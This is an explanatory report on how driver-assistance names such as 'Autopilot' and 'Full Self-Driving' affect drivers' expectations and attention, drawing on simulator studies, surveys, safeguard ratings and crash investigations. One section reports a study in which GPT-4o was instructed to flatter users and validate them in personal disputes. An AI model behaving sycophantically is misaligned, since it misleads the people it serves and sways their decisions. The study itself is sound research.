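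The recruitment for the study suggests that even a plain description can raise expectations. The advertisement for volunteers did not name the system and said only that the car could control its speed and stay in its lane without the driver using their hands or feet. According to the researchers, many people still arrived expecting the car to be more capable of driving itself than it was. The training seems to have corrected these expectations. This observation is anecdotal, and people who were already excited about self-driving cars may have been more likely to volunteer.

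### Crashes in a German simulator

Researchers can test a more dangerous situation in a simulator. For *Introduction Matters* (2018), Moritz Körber, Eva Baseler and Klaus Bengler gave 40 people one of two introductions to a simulated Level 3 car. *Human Factors Research*, an article by the simulator company Realtime Technologies, describes the two versions as nearly identical. One group heard about the benefits of automated driving, with no reminder that accidents could happen, and the other heard what could go wrong.

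The first group trusted the car more and spent more time looking at a task unrelated to driving. The warier group took control unprompted 2.5 times as often. When an obstacle appeared and the car signaled drivers to take over, the trusting drivers took 1.15 seconds longer to do so. At 60 mph, a car travels about 100 feet in that time. Six of the trusting drivers hit the obstacle, and none of the wary drivers did.

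Six crashes is a small number, but it would be surprising for all of them to fall in one group by luck. With 20 people in each group, and assuming the introduction made no difference, the probability that all six would be in the trusting group is

(20/40) × (19/39) × (18/38) × (17/37) × (16/36) × (15/35) ≈ 0.01, or about 1 in 100.

A few sentences of introduction can therefore affect whether a driver avoids a crash, at least in a simulator. The AutonoDrive experiment did not find this effect, possibly because its handoff took place on a clear road, where a slow response had no consequences. The drivers in the simulator were also busy with another task.

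The result does not apply directly to product names, because the researchers changed the introduction, not the name. It also concerns Level 3, which is designed to let drivers look away. Drivers of a Level 2 car should already be watching the road and would be more likely to see an obstacle before any alert, but the car may give no alert at all. People in a simulator also know they can't be hurt, so they may take risks they would avoid on a highway.

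### What regular users say they do

Experiments with beginners leave out owners, who have had time to learn what their cars can do. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024) surveyed about 600 people who regularly used one of three Level 2 systems. Among Super Cruise users, 53% said they were comfortable treating the system as self-driving, compared with 42% of users of Tesla's Autopilot and 12% of users of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist.

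In all three groups, people reported being more likely to do things unrelated to driving when the system was on. Super Cruise and Autopilot users were especially likely to report activities that took their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road. Many also thought they could do these things better and more often when it was on.

Reports of lockouts give a rough check on these answers. Both Super Cruise and Autopilot shut down and will not restart if a driver keeps ignoring warnings. About 40% of their users told IIHS that the system had switched off and would not reactivate. Some had confused a brief pause with a lockout, so the true figure is lower, but many of these users had probably ignored repeated warnings. Some drivers also said they had needed to take over suddenly while doing something they shouldn't have been.

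These findings are all self-reported, and owners may have forgotten what they did or preferred not to admit it. The word "comfortable" also describes an attitude, and a person can feel comfortable treating a car as self-driving but still watch the road most of the time.

### Why the ranking does not follow the names

When people heard only the names, "Autopilot" ranked highest of these three for hands-off driving and "Super Cruise" lowest. Among regular users, however, Super Cruise ranked first, which suggests that names were not the main influence on behavior.

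The order of the top two, Super Cruise and Autopilot, could be due to chance. The 11-point gap between them has a standard error of about 5 points, which gives a rough 95% interval of 1 to 21 points. But the names would not easily explain even a tie, because Super Cruise scored much lower on hands-off driving when people judged by name alone. The 30-point gap between Autopilot and ProPILOT Assist is far too large to be due to chance.

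The three systems differ in many ways besides their names, as IIHS pointed out when it published the results. The table combines that account with details from a later IIHS survey, *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*.

| | Super Cruise | Autopilot | ProPILOT Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users comfortable treating it as self-driving | 53% | 42% | 12% |
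| Allows hands-free driving | Yes, in some conditions | No | No |
| If the driver steers a little | Steering support pauses | Steering support switches off | Steering support stays on |
| Locks out drivers who ignore warnings | Yes | Yes | No |
| Owners surveyed | Mostly men, most over 50 | Mostly men, a quarter under 35 | Men and women about equally, with a wider spread of ages |

The systems' designs fit the ranking better than their names do. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, so its users spend long periods in a car that steers itself, which probably affects how they think of it. ProPILOT Assist requires hands on the wheel and keeps helping when the driver makes a small correction, so the driver and the car steer together. Autopilot also requires hands on the wheel, but drivers who correct its steering have to switch it on again, which may encourage them to leave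 the steering entirely to the car.

However, three systems are too few to rule out almost any explanation. Comparing two versions of ProPILOT Assist would be a better test. Of the surveyed owners, who had the older version, 12% said they were comfortable treating it as self-driving. The newer version allows hands-free driving. If a much larger share of its users said the same, the name could hardly be the reason, because both versions have the same one.

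Advertising can encourage the same behavior as design. Television commercials for Super Cruise showed drivers patting their laps and clapping along to a song, which may have shaped owners' expectations more than the word "Cruise" did. IIHS still thought that names probably contributed, since "Autopilot" recalls the systems in airliners and "Assist" suggests help for a driver who remains in charge. The low figure for ProPILOT Assist is consistent with that view, but the hands-on design could explain it equally well.

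Part of the ranking may also reflect differences between owners that existed before they bought their cars. Owners chose their own cars, and a person who wants to drive hands-free has a good reason to choose a Cadillac with Super Cruise over a Nissan that forbids it. Mueller and colleagues warn that, for this reason, the findings may not apply to other groups of owners.

Good performance can make drivers less attentive, whatever the product is called. In *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* (Li, 2025), people worked with an automated car through 16 simulator trials. When the system was more reliable, they trusted it more but were less aware of their surroundings. An owner whose car has steered through hundreds of highway trips without trouble may likewise stop watching closely, even if the system has a modest name like "DriveAssist".

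## Why would a name affect how closely people supervise a machine?

A name can affect supervision because people decide how closely to watch a machine partly from what they expect it to do. The proposed explanation has four steps:

1. The name sets an expectation. A driver hears "Autopilot" and supposes that the car will seldom need help.
2. The expectation sets the driver's initial trust in the car.
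3. Trust sets how often the driver checks what the car is doing.
4. Failures are rare, so the driver sees little that would correct the original expectation.

Researchers have tested these steps separately, but nobody seems to have changed only a name and followed drivers through all four. The IIHS survey supports the first step, since respondents' answers about what was safe varied with the system's name. The evidence for the other steps comes mostly from experiments that changed a system's description or its reliability. That evidence suggests that a name matters most at the start and that experience with the system soon matters more.

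### Trust before experience

*Trust in automation* (2004), by the University of Iowa engineers Lee and See, gives the most useful account of the second step. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. The agent can be a person or a machine.

People base their trust in a machine on how it has performed, how it works, and what its designers built it to do. A new user has no record of its performance and rarely knows how it works, but a written description may make its purpose obvious. Lee and See cite an experiment in which operators who read such a description began with high trust based on purpose alone. A product name is a very short description of purpose, so a buyer can learn from the words "Full Self-Driving" what the system is supposed to do before seeing it operate.

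People also trust whole categories. They trust an engineer they have never met because they know that engineers need training and must follow rules. A driver who thinks a car's "Autopilot" is the same kind of thing as an airliner's may trust it for a similar reason. Lee and See warn that if the person has chosen the wrong category, such trust can collapse when something unusual happens.

None of this research tested car names. The closest evidence is the German simulator experiment, in which drivers who heard only about the benefits of automation trusted the car more than those who heard what could go wrong.

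### Does a trusting user check less?

Lee and See describe trust and reliance as a loop. People use a machine they trust, see it work, and trust it more. They may also check it less often, so they can miss occasional faults and go on trusting it. In an extreme case, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*'s automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground.

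Workload, as well as trust, affects how closely people check automation. In one experiment that Lee and See review, people whose only task was to monitor automation caught almost all of its failures. In others, people who had other tasks to do at the same time were worse at noticing when highly reliable automation failed. Researchers found the same thing when they repeated that work with experienced pilots and with less frequent failures. Even pilots monitor automation poorly when they are busy, which weakens the defense that "Autopilot" is a safe name for anyone who understands it as pilots do.

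People's general trust in machines also seems to be a poor guide to whether they will trust a particular machine too much. In another study in the review, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency toward automation detected 53% of an automated system's failures, while low scorers detected only 19%.

A name might affect behavior without changing trust. In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) studied 26 people. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set speed and a safe distance from the car in front while the driver steers. When the system failed, drivers' reactions depended on their mental model of it but not on how much they trusted it. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed an effect of trust. Still, it suggests that measuring only drivers' trust in a car could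 miss some of the harm a name does.

### How long would a modest name keep a driver watching?

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how the influence of a name could fade. It uses Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising a belief as evidence comes in.

Suppose one driver, whose car has a modest name, expects it to fail about once in 10 hours. Another driver, whose car has an inflated name, expects one failure in 100 hours. Statisticians can represent each belief as a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution, which works as if the driver had already seen *a* hours with a failure and *b* hours without one. The expected failure rate is *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*).

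The first driver starts at Beta(1, 9) and the second at Beta(1, 99). Each hour without a failure adds 1 to b, so after n such hours their estimates of the hourly failure rate are

- modest name: 1 ÷ (10 + n)
- inflated name: 1 ÷ (100 + n)

Suppose also that both drivers stop watching closely once their estimate falls to 0.01 failures an hour. The second driver starts at that estimate, so stops watching closely at once. The first driver, who was given the modest name, also stops eventually, but only when 10 + n = 100, which is after 90 hours, or about three months of driving for an hour a day.

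The first driver may not have overestimated the car's reliability. If the car fails once in 200 hours on average, it has about a 64% chance (0.995⁹⁰) of getting through the first 90 hours without a failure, and an estimate of one failure in 100 hours is too pessimistic. The mistake is to stop watching because failures are rare. Checking a machine less as its failures become rarer can be sensible if a missed failure does little harm, but on a highway one missed failure can kill someone.

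If the first driver noticed a failure while watching, the estimate would become 2 ÷ (10 + n), and the driver would keep watching until hour 190. This helps only if the driver recognizes the failure and survives it.

How firmly the driver holds the original belief also matters. A driver who starts at Beta(10, 90) also expects one failure in 10 hours, but is as sure of it as if they had 100 hours of experience. This driver would stop watching only after 900 failure-free hours. A name alone gives people little reason to be that sure, but a convincing explanation of where and why the system fails might give them enough.

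Real drivers don't do these sums, and real failures cluster in places such as construction zones rather than being spread evenly over time. A driver can therefore spend hundreds of hours in easy conditions and learn almost nothing about how the system performs in difficult ones.

### When experience corrects a false expectation

Beggiato and Krems (2013) tested what happens when drivers with a false impression of a system run into its failures. Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes when interacting with in-vehicle automation*, describes the experiment in detail. Fifty-one people, in three groups of 17, read about an adaptive cruise control system. One group read a correct description, another read an idealized version that left out the system's problems, and the third read a version that added problems which never occurred. Everyone then drove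 the same 56 km of simulated highway three times over six weeks, with an identical system.

Experience corrected most of the false beliefs, and all three groups' mental models moved toward that of the correctly informed group. Trust grew steadily in that group and, from a lower starting point, in the group that had read about imaginary problems. In the group given the idealized description, trust fell steadily and did not recover. That group ended with the lowest trust of the three, as the AAA Foundation noted in its report. A company that oversells a system may therefore leave customers trusting the system less than if they had known the truth.

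The experiment also measured how watchful drivers were by giving them a visual task to do throughout each drive. An alert driver would be expected to do less of the task when trouble was likely. Correctly informed drivers cut back in situations where the system might fail, while those given the idealized description did so only after a failure had surprised them. Outside a simulator, that first failure could cause a crash.

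The drivers who had read about imaginary problems are the closest match to the driver whose system has a modest name. They started out wary, but the problems never occurred, and they were less watchful by the second drive, much sooner than the 90 hours in the calculation. Warnings about real limitations also lost their effect. In a follow-up on public roads, 15 drivers read the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times in two months. Their trust leveled off after the fifth drive, or about 3.5 hours, and they tended to forget limitations they had not experienced.

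The AutonoDrive experiment had a less reassuring result. After the drive, the two groups' confidence that the car would avoid a crash differed significantly in only three of the eight dangerous situations, down from all eight. But the AAA Foundation report shows that the gap narrowed because the DriveAssist drivers became more confident, significantly so in five of the eight situations. The AutonoDrive drivers' confidence did not change significantly in any of them.

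Driving corrects a false belief only if the drive tests it, so some false beliefs survived. After driving, 84% of the DriveAssist group knew that the system did not respond to vehicles beside the car, compared with 44% of the AutonoDrive group, and neither figure had changed significantly.

### A month with Volvo's Pilot Assist

The most widely reported evidence on how supervision changes over time comes from an IIHS and Massachusetts Institute of Technology study, *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021). Ten volunteers from the Boston area each borrowed a Volvo S90 for a month, and cameras filmed what they did. The car had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

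In *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), IIHS announced that drivers who had grown used to Pilot Assist were over 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. It later found errors in how staff had coded the video and raised the figure to 17. The correction presents the new figure as a comparison with the start of the study, but in the tables of a follow-up, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), 17 is the comparison with manual driving, and the odds rose about tenfold between the first and second halves of the month.

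Both numbers make the behavior sound more alarming than it was. In the second half of the month, these drivers had both hands off the wheel for 6.2% of the time they used Pilot Assist, compared with 0.6% when driving manually. The usable highway footage for that period includes only about one hour of Pilot Assist across all ten drivers, so the hands-off driving adds up to roughly four minutes. The increase is credible, but its size is very uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for the 17-fold figure runs from 3 to 88.

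The follow-up added two groups, who drove the same cars after Volvo had updated the software. In the table, "other tasks" means handling a phone, the car's controls, food or similar items. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for weeks 1–2 and the second for weeks 3–4.

| | Group A (10 drivers) | Group B (10 drivers) | Group C (9 drivers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training emphasized | Limitations | Limitations | Benefits |
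| Total hours using Pilot Assist | 1.6, then 1.0 | 2.4, then 0.6 | 18.0, then 7.9 |
| Time on other tasks, Pilot Assist | 5.7%, then 18.8% | 7.4%, then 24.7% | 31.8%, then 33.7% |
| Time on other tasks, manual driving | 12.1%, then 16.8% | 12.8%, then 9.6% | 15.2%, then 18.7% |
| Time with both hands off the wheel, Pilot Assist | 0.5%, then 6.2% | 0.1%, then 0% | 1.5%, then 2.0% |

Groups A and B were cautious at first, doing fewer other things while driving with Pilot Assist than without it, but became less careful later. Group B kept their hands on the wheel but spent more time on activities like eating and grooming. Group C was distracted from the beginning. That fits the idea that an enthusiastic introduction weakens supervision, but Group C also drove more and had newer software. The journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*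 (2025), suggests that driving a lot on roads where the system works well may have led to distraction sooner.

The name can't explain these differences, because it was the same for all three groups. The study also doesn't show that modest names fail, because it included no other name for comparison. "Pilot Assist" is also only partly modest, as the IIHS survey results for the similar "ProPilot Assist" suggest.

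### Names, design and driver monitoring

Design seems to affect long-term supervision more than a name does. Reagan and colleagues reported that drivers in the original Volvo group were no more disengaged when using adaptive cruise control alone than when driving manually. Disengagement increased with Pilot Assist, which also steers.

Updates to the car may have mattered too. In 2018 Volvo made the hands-on-wheel warning more urgent, with a symbol that turned from amber to red and tones that sped up. It had also changed the software so that drivers could steer a little without switching off the car's steering support. In the second half of the month, the average spell of hands-off driving with Pilot Assist lasted 11.1 seconds in Group A, before the updates, and 3.8 seconds in Group C, after them. Reagan and colleagues think the updates probably contributed to the difference.

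The new warning did not keep Group C's attention on driving, though. The system used a steering wheel sensor, which could detect whether drivers were holding the wheel but not whether they were watching the road. Drivers could avoid the warning by keeping one hand on the wheel while using the other for something else, and they did other tasks for about a third of the time they used Pilot Assist. Reagan and colleagues therefore favor monitoring that tracks the driver's head or eyes, because it acts directly on the third step in the chain by prompting drivers to look at the road however much they trust the car.

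Making drivers watch the road doesn't change what they expect the car to do, so an inflated name can still be dangerous in a car that monitors its driver.

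## Can warnings, qualifiers or training correct a misleading name?

Warnings, qualifiers and training can each correct part of a false impression, but no published test seems to show that any of them fully corrects the effect of a misleading name. A qualifier such as "(Supervised)" has to change what people believe the product does. A warning has to do the same, and people must also notice it and remember it when they need it. Training can add practice if drivers are willing to complete it. A fourth remedy, design that enforces attention, targets drivers' behavior regardless of what they believe.

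### Adding "(Supervised)" to the name

Nobody seems to have run a randomized test comparing the names "Full Self-Driving" and "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". The closest evidence is *What Does It Mean?* (Moss, Behailu and Jordan, 2026), a survey by the polling company Ipsos for the UK's Department for Transport. In March 2025, 2,186 people aged 16 to 75 answered questions about both names.

| Answer | Full Self-Driving | Full Self-Driving (Supervised) |
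|---|---|---|
| The driver need not pay attention | 12% | 4% |
| The driver must be ready to take over in some situations | 32% | 39% |
| The driver must pay full attention (correct) | 33% | 36% |
| Don't know how much attention is needed | 23% | 21% |
| The driver can take their hands off the wheel | 32% | 22% |
| The driver can watch TV on the built-in screen | 18% | 13% |
| The driver can use a hand-held phone | 18% | 12% |
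| The driver can sleep or drink alcohol | 8% | 5% |

When the name included "supervised", far fewer people thought the driver could ignore the road entirely, but the share who knew that the driver must pay full attention rose by only 3 points. The main shift was toward the belief that the driver must be ready to take over in some situations, which is roughly the rule for a Level 3 car. These two wrong answers together came to 44% for each name, allowing for rounding. Perhaps "supervised" makes people think of a manager who checks on staff now and then.

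The answers about specific activities improved more. In a sample this large, chance could account for only about 3 points of the 10-point gap on hands-off driving. Question order is a more serious problem, because the same people judged both names and always judged "(Supervised)" second. After answering a question about "Full Self-Driving", they will notice the added word and may suppose that their answer should change. A car buyer normally sees only one of the names, so the word probably has less effect in a showroom than in the survey.

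Even with the qualifier, 58% of people who said they knew a great deal about self-driving cars underestimated the attention that "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" needs, compared with 24% of people who had never heard of such cars. In the first group, 37% thought the driver could watch TV. Enthusiasts may be more likely than other people to buy the software, so the qualifier may prevent fewer misunderstandings among buyers than the national averages suggest.

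Even so, the qualifying word is easy to add, and people who never open a manual can still see it. It seems to make the worst misunderstanding rarer, which is a good reason to include it, but that doesn't mean the full name is clear.

### Standard names

A more ambitious option is to describe every company's system in the same plain terms. *Clearing the Confusion* (2022), by AAA, Consumer Reports, J.D. Power, the National Safety Council, PAVE and SAE, recommends standard names for driver assistance features. It calls a Level 2 system "Active Driving Assistance" and defines it as a feature that the driver must "constantly supervise".

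The six organizations did not intend these terms to replace brand names, so a carmaker could list "Active Driving Assistance" on a specification sheet and still sell the system as "Autopilot". Consumer Reports notes that adoption is also voluntary, but describes wide industry support for clearer terms. The list should help shoppers identify cars with equivalent features, but the brand name remains the most prominent name on the product.

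People can misunderstand plain names too. More than half of the people in the Ipsos survey wrongly described what "Lane Keeping Assist" does. Even when told that cruise control maintains a set speed, 27% thought that the driver could pay less than full attention. People also made the opposite mistake, with 42% thinking that an "Automated Lane Keeping System", which does drive the car on motorways, needed their full attention.

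In a small German experiment, people understood the driver's role better when system names described it and were shown with reminders. Czupi and Shi (2025), in *Supporting Users' Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*, showed 37 people videos of dashboard displays for seven systems. One group saw names such as "Assisted Mode", with reminders such as "Please supervise and correct". The other saw marketing-style names such as "Premium Cruise" and no reminders. The first group answered 73% of questions about their role correctly, compared with 50% for the second.

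The scores for knowing which activities each system permits were 53% and 44%, a difference that could be due to chance. Because the names and reminders changed together, the experiment can't show which of them helped. The reminders probably accounted for much of the improvement, since over half of the group that saw them reported using them to answer the questions. All the participants worked for Germany's highway research institute, though not in automotive engineering. No published experiment seems to compare "Active Driving Assistance" with a brand name.

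### A warning on a flattering chatbot

The largest recent test of whether a warning can counter a product's influence involved a chatbot. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) analyzed data from 2,610 people who discussed a real dispute from their lives with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. A sycophantic chatbot flatters users and agrees with them even when they are wrong. The researchers had instructed this one to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and morally acceptable.

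Each person exchanged eight messages with the chatbot. The only difference between the four groups was a banner that stayed above the conversation:

- **No label:** no banner.
- **Basic:** "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- **Sycophancy:** a statement that the chatbot is AI, followed by "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- **Impact:** the sycophancy warning, plus a sentence about harm to people's relationships and well-being.

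Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot. They also rated whether they had been in the right and whether they should apologize, do something to make things better or change their own behavior. The researchers combined the last three ratings into a measure of willingness to repair the relationship.

The table shows each banner's effect compared with no label, in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). If ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of −0.18 puts the average person who saw the warning at about the 43rd percentile of those who saw no label. A useful warning would lower the first five measures and raise the last.

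| Measure | Basic | Sycophancy | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | No clear effect | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | No clear effect | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Belief that it was objective | No clear effect | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | No clear effect | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

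The basic banner had no detectable effect on any measure. The two explicit warnings made people slightly more critical of the chatbot, and the impact warning also lowered their opinion of the quality of its answers. None of the effects in the last two rows was statistically significant. People warned that the chatbot might wrongly side with them were about as sure of themselves, and about as unwilling to make amends, as people who saw no banner or warning.

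Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see an AI without reducing its influence, but their data support a weaker claim. The impact banner's effect on people's belief that they were right (−0.09) was nearly as large as its effect on trust in the chatbot's performance (−0.11), though only the second was significant. The 95% interval for the first runs from −0.20 to +0.02, so a small but useful benefit is still possible, given that the researchers had chosen 0.15 as the smallest effect worth detecting. The experiment also cannot show how much of the flattery's influence a warning removed, because every participant talked to a flattering chatbot.

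A customer can read a warning, accept it and still act on the impression it was meant to correct. These results therefore matter when a company cites a disclaimer as proof that customers knew the truth. The AutonoDrive road test gave a hint of the same problem, since many drivers called the name exaggerated but the group as a whole still overestimated what the car could do.

The comparison with product names is weak in other ways. The researchers did not vary the chatbot's name, and flattery works on people's feelings about themselves. The warnings did not reduce how understood and cared for people felt, which may explain why the advice kept its influence. Drivers have no similar emotional stake in whether a car can handle a construction zone. A driving warning can also tell people exactly what to do, such as keep watching the road, whereas these banners only described a fault in the chatbot.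 The researchers also measured what people said they should do after one conversation, not whether they apologized.

One explanation Ibrahim and colleagues suggest is that people often accept that a risk exists but think it applies to others. This could also be true of drivers, who may agree that motorists in general trust "Autopilot" too much but see no reason to change their own habits.

### "Can make mistakes" notices

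Chatbot companies more often use a general notice about errors. Kıyak and colleagues, in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested one on 186 fourth-year medical students. The students diagnosed three written cases and then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the diagnosis they had not chosen. Half of the students, chosen at random, also saw the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The notice did not significantly change how far students followed the advice.

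The researchers deliberately gave each case signs of both diagnoses, so a student who switched was not necessarily making a mistake. The trial shows that the notice didn't make students more resistant to advice in general, but not whether it would have helped them catch an obvious error.

Disclaimers sometimes change what people do. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), Bo and colleagues gave people a language model's advice on numerical estimates, and fewer adopted its figure outright when the advice came with a disclaimer. The researchers warn that such results may not carry over to other tasks. Greater caution helps only when the advice is wrong.

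Asking people whether a notice affected them is a poor substitute for watching what they do. In a small survey reported in *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), 52 people rated a disclaimer's influence almost as highly when there was no disclaimer as when there was one.

In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed this research and judged that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the remedies studied. Describing where a particular AI tends to fail looked more promising, and in one study they reviewed, it helped people catch errors in three kinds of task.

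Making answers easier to check can also help. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with a language model's answers. Sources led people to rely less on wrong answers, while explanations led them to rely more on both right and wrong answers.

For a car, this suggests that "may misread lane markings in construction zones" would be a better warning than "always stay attentive", because the driver learns from it when to be most careful. The driver still has to remember the warning, and in Beggiato's road study, people who had read the owner's manual tended to forget the limitations they never encountered.

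### Training that drivers will use

Training has to give drivers an accurate mental model of where the car fails and a habit of watching for those failures. Teaching them the rule is not enough, since 88 of the 90 drivers in the AutonoDrive test already knew it before they set off. Most owners get no such training and learn by trial and error.

The AAA Foundation, in *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (2025), looked for training that drivers would choose to use. Owners in its focus groups wanted to learn at their own pace and rejected the idea of a demonstration by dealership staff. The researchers then sent volunteers on a 107-mile drive in a Ford Mustang Mach-E. Half could watch a video while parked, and the other half could play short interactive lessons at set points along the route. Everyone also had a flip-book on the passenger seat. The researchers did not tell anyone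 to use these materials.

The interactive lessons were the most popular, and more than 80% of the people offered them completed most or all of them, but the researchers did not test whether the training worked. The completion rate is encouraging, though these people were taking part in a study and believed the car was a prototype. The researchers also chose quiet, straight stretches of road for the lessons, which a carmaker could not easily do for every customer.

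Another study gives some reason to doubt that training keeps drivers attentive. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) followed 14 people who had never used a Level 2 system as they drove a borrowed Tesla Model 3 for a month. Each received half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour on the road, far more than most buyers get. Over the month, they still spent more and more time looking away from the road and doing other things around the time of the car's attention warnings. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show whether they would have been less attentive without the training.

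The content of training matters as much as the amount. In the AutonoDrive test, people who had watched a researcher demonstrate the system kept their feet furthest from the pedals. A salesperson who appears to be explaining a misleading name could reinforce it by showing off what the car can do.

### Design that enforces attention

Safeguards built into the car apply to every driver on every trip, including those who borrowed the car or ignored the manual. According to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024), good safeguards should check both where the driver is looking and whether their hands are on the wheel or ready to take it. If the driver stops paying attention, two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a light, should start within 10 seconds. A third kind of alert or an emergency slowdown should follow before 20 seconds. The car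 should be slowing down by 35 seconds, and it should call for help and keep the automation off for the rest of that drive.

IIHS engineers tested 14 partial automation systems by covering the camera, hiding the driver's face, looking down and taking their hands off the wheel. With hands-free systems, they also held a foam block the size of a phone. IIHS rated one system acceptable overall, two marginal and 11 poor. The table shows some results from IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards*.

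| System | Overall | Driver monitoring | Attention reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus Teammate with Advanced Drive | Acceptable | Marginal | Good |
| GM Super Cruise | Marginal | Poor | Good |
| Ford BlueCruise | Poor | Acceptable | Good |
| Ford Adaptive Cruise Control with Stop & Go and Lane Centering Assist | Poor | Acceptable | Good |
| Genesis Smart Cruise Control/Lane Following Assist | Poor | Poor | Poor |
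| Tesla Autopilot | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Beta) | Poor | Poor | Acceptable |

A modest name did not guarantee good safeguards. Ford's two systems earned the same ratings in all three columns, although one has a catchy brand name and the other a literal one. The Genesis system also has a fairly literal name, but the car took no emergency action when a driver ignored repeated warnings.

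These ratings apply to 2021–24 models, not the newest cars, and the Tesla software predated the company's December 2023 recall. IIHS rated the equipment, not its effect on crashes.

During the month-long Tesla study, Autopilot judged attention only by whether the driver was turning the wheel slightly. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (IIHS, 2024) reports 3,858 warnings in just over 12,000 miles, or about one every three miles. Drivers usually responded within about three seconds by nudging the wheel, and only 72 warnings escalated.

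Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first warnings rose by 26% and the rate of escalations fell by 64%. Drivers had learned how long they could look away and how to stop a warning before it escalated. The system changed their behavior, which researchers have not shown for most written notices, but it rewarded moving the wheel, not paying attention. About half of the warnings went to people who already had a hand on the wheel, so they had good reason to treat the warning as a nuisance rather than a sign that their attention had lapsed.

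If a camera tracked drivers' eyes, they would find it harder to clear warnings by nudging the steering wheel, but it may still not stop people determined to misuse the system. In the Tesla study, 16 warnings escalated to a lockout, and one driver accounted for 12 of them.

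## Have misleading names been linked to crashes, and who has been held liable?

US investigators have criticized the name "Autopilot" and linked fatal crashes to drivers who relied too much on the system, but no crash data show how much the name contributed. In 2025 a Florida jury held Tesla partly liable for a death in a crash involving Autopilot. The plaintiffs' lawyers used Tesla's marketing as evidence, but the jurors had to decide whether the car's design and warnings were defective, not whether its name was misleading. Tesla has appealed.

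### What investigators said about the name

On May 7, 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove at 74 mph into the side of a truck that was turning across the highway, killing the Tesla's driver. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) that the crash happened because the truck driver failed to yield and the car's driver relied too much on the automation to react. It also found that Autopilot's design contributed by letting him stop paying attention for long periods.

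Board member Christopher Hart discussed the name in a separate statement, which the chairman, Robert Sumwalt, joined. Hart wrote that airline pilots know they still have a crucial role when the autopilot is on, but that "Joe and Suzy Public" may conclude from the name that they "need not pay any attention to the driving task".

This was an expert opinion, not a finding of the investigation. Hart listed the name as one of several problems, along with the fact that few owners read the manual and some test how far they can push the car. The board did not criticize the name in its formal findings. It stated that the driver didn't understand the system's limits, but that investigators could not determine why he was inattentive.

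The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, also investigated after the Williston crash. It closed that investigation in January 2017 without a recall (*Automatic vehicle control systems*, 2017). When a much larger investigation ended in April 2024, NHTSA criticized the name itself. It wrote in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) that "Autopilot" "elicits the idea of drivers not being in control" and may lead them to trust the automation too much. It noted that other carmakers generally use more cautious words such as "assist", "sense" or "team".

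NHTSA cited no survey or experiment for this view. Its closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), explained the safety defect without mentioning the name. According to the summary, Autopilot did a lot of the driving and was easy to switch on, but did too little to keep drivers attentive. NHTSA called this mismatch a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do.

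### The crash counts

NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes, reported up to August 30, 2023, in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. It based its conclusions on 467 of them.

| NHTSA's classification | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| **Included:** front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | 13 |
| **Included:** car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
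| **Included:** driver apparently switched off the steering without realizing | 111 | 0 |
| **Excluded:** other vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| **Excluded:** too little information | 131 | 4 |
| **Excluded:** unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 81 | 7 |
| **Excluded:** Full Self-Driving (Beta) in use | 75 | 1 |
| **Excluded:** other | 37 | 0 |
| Total | 956 | 29 |

The 13 fatal crashes that NHTSA included killed 14 people. The figure of 467 leaves out crashes with Full Self-Driving (Beta) and any that NHTSA never heard about, so it is not a full count of crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance.

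The 211 frontal crashes are the best evidence of poor supervision by drivers. For 109 of them, NHTSA could measure how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. The hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 cases, or about 500 feet of road at 70 mph, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those. In 82% of the 135 crashes with data on drivers' reactions, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

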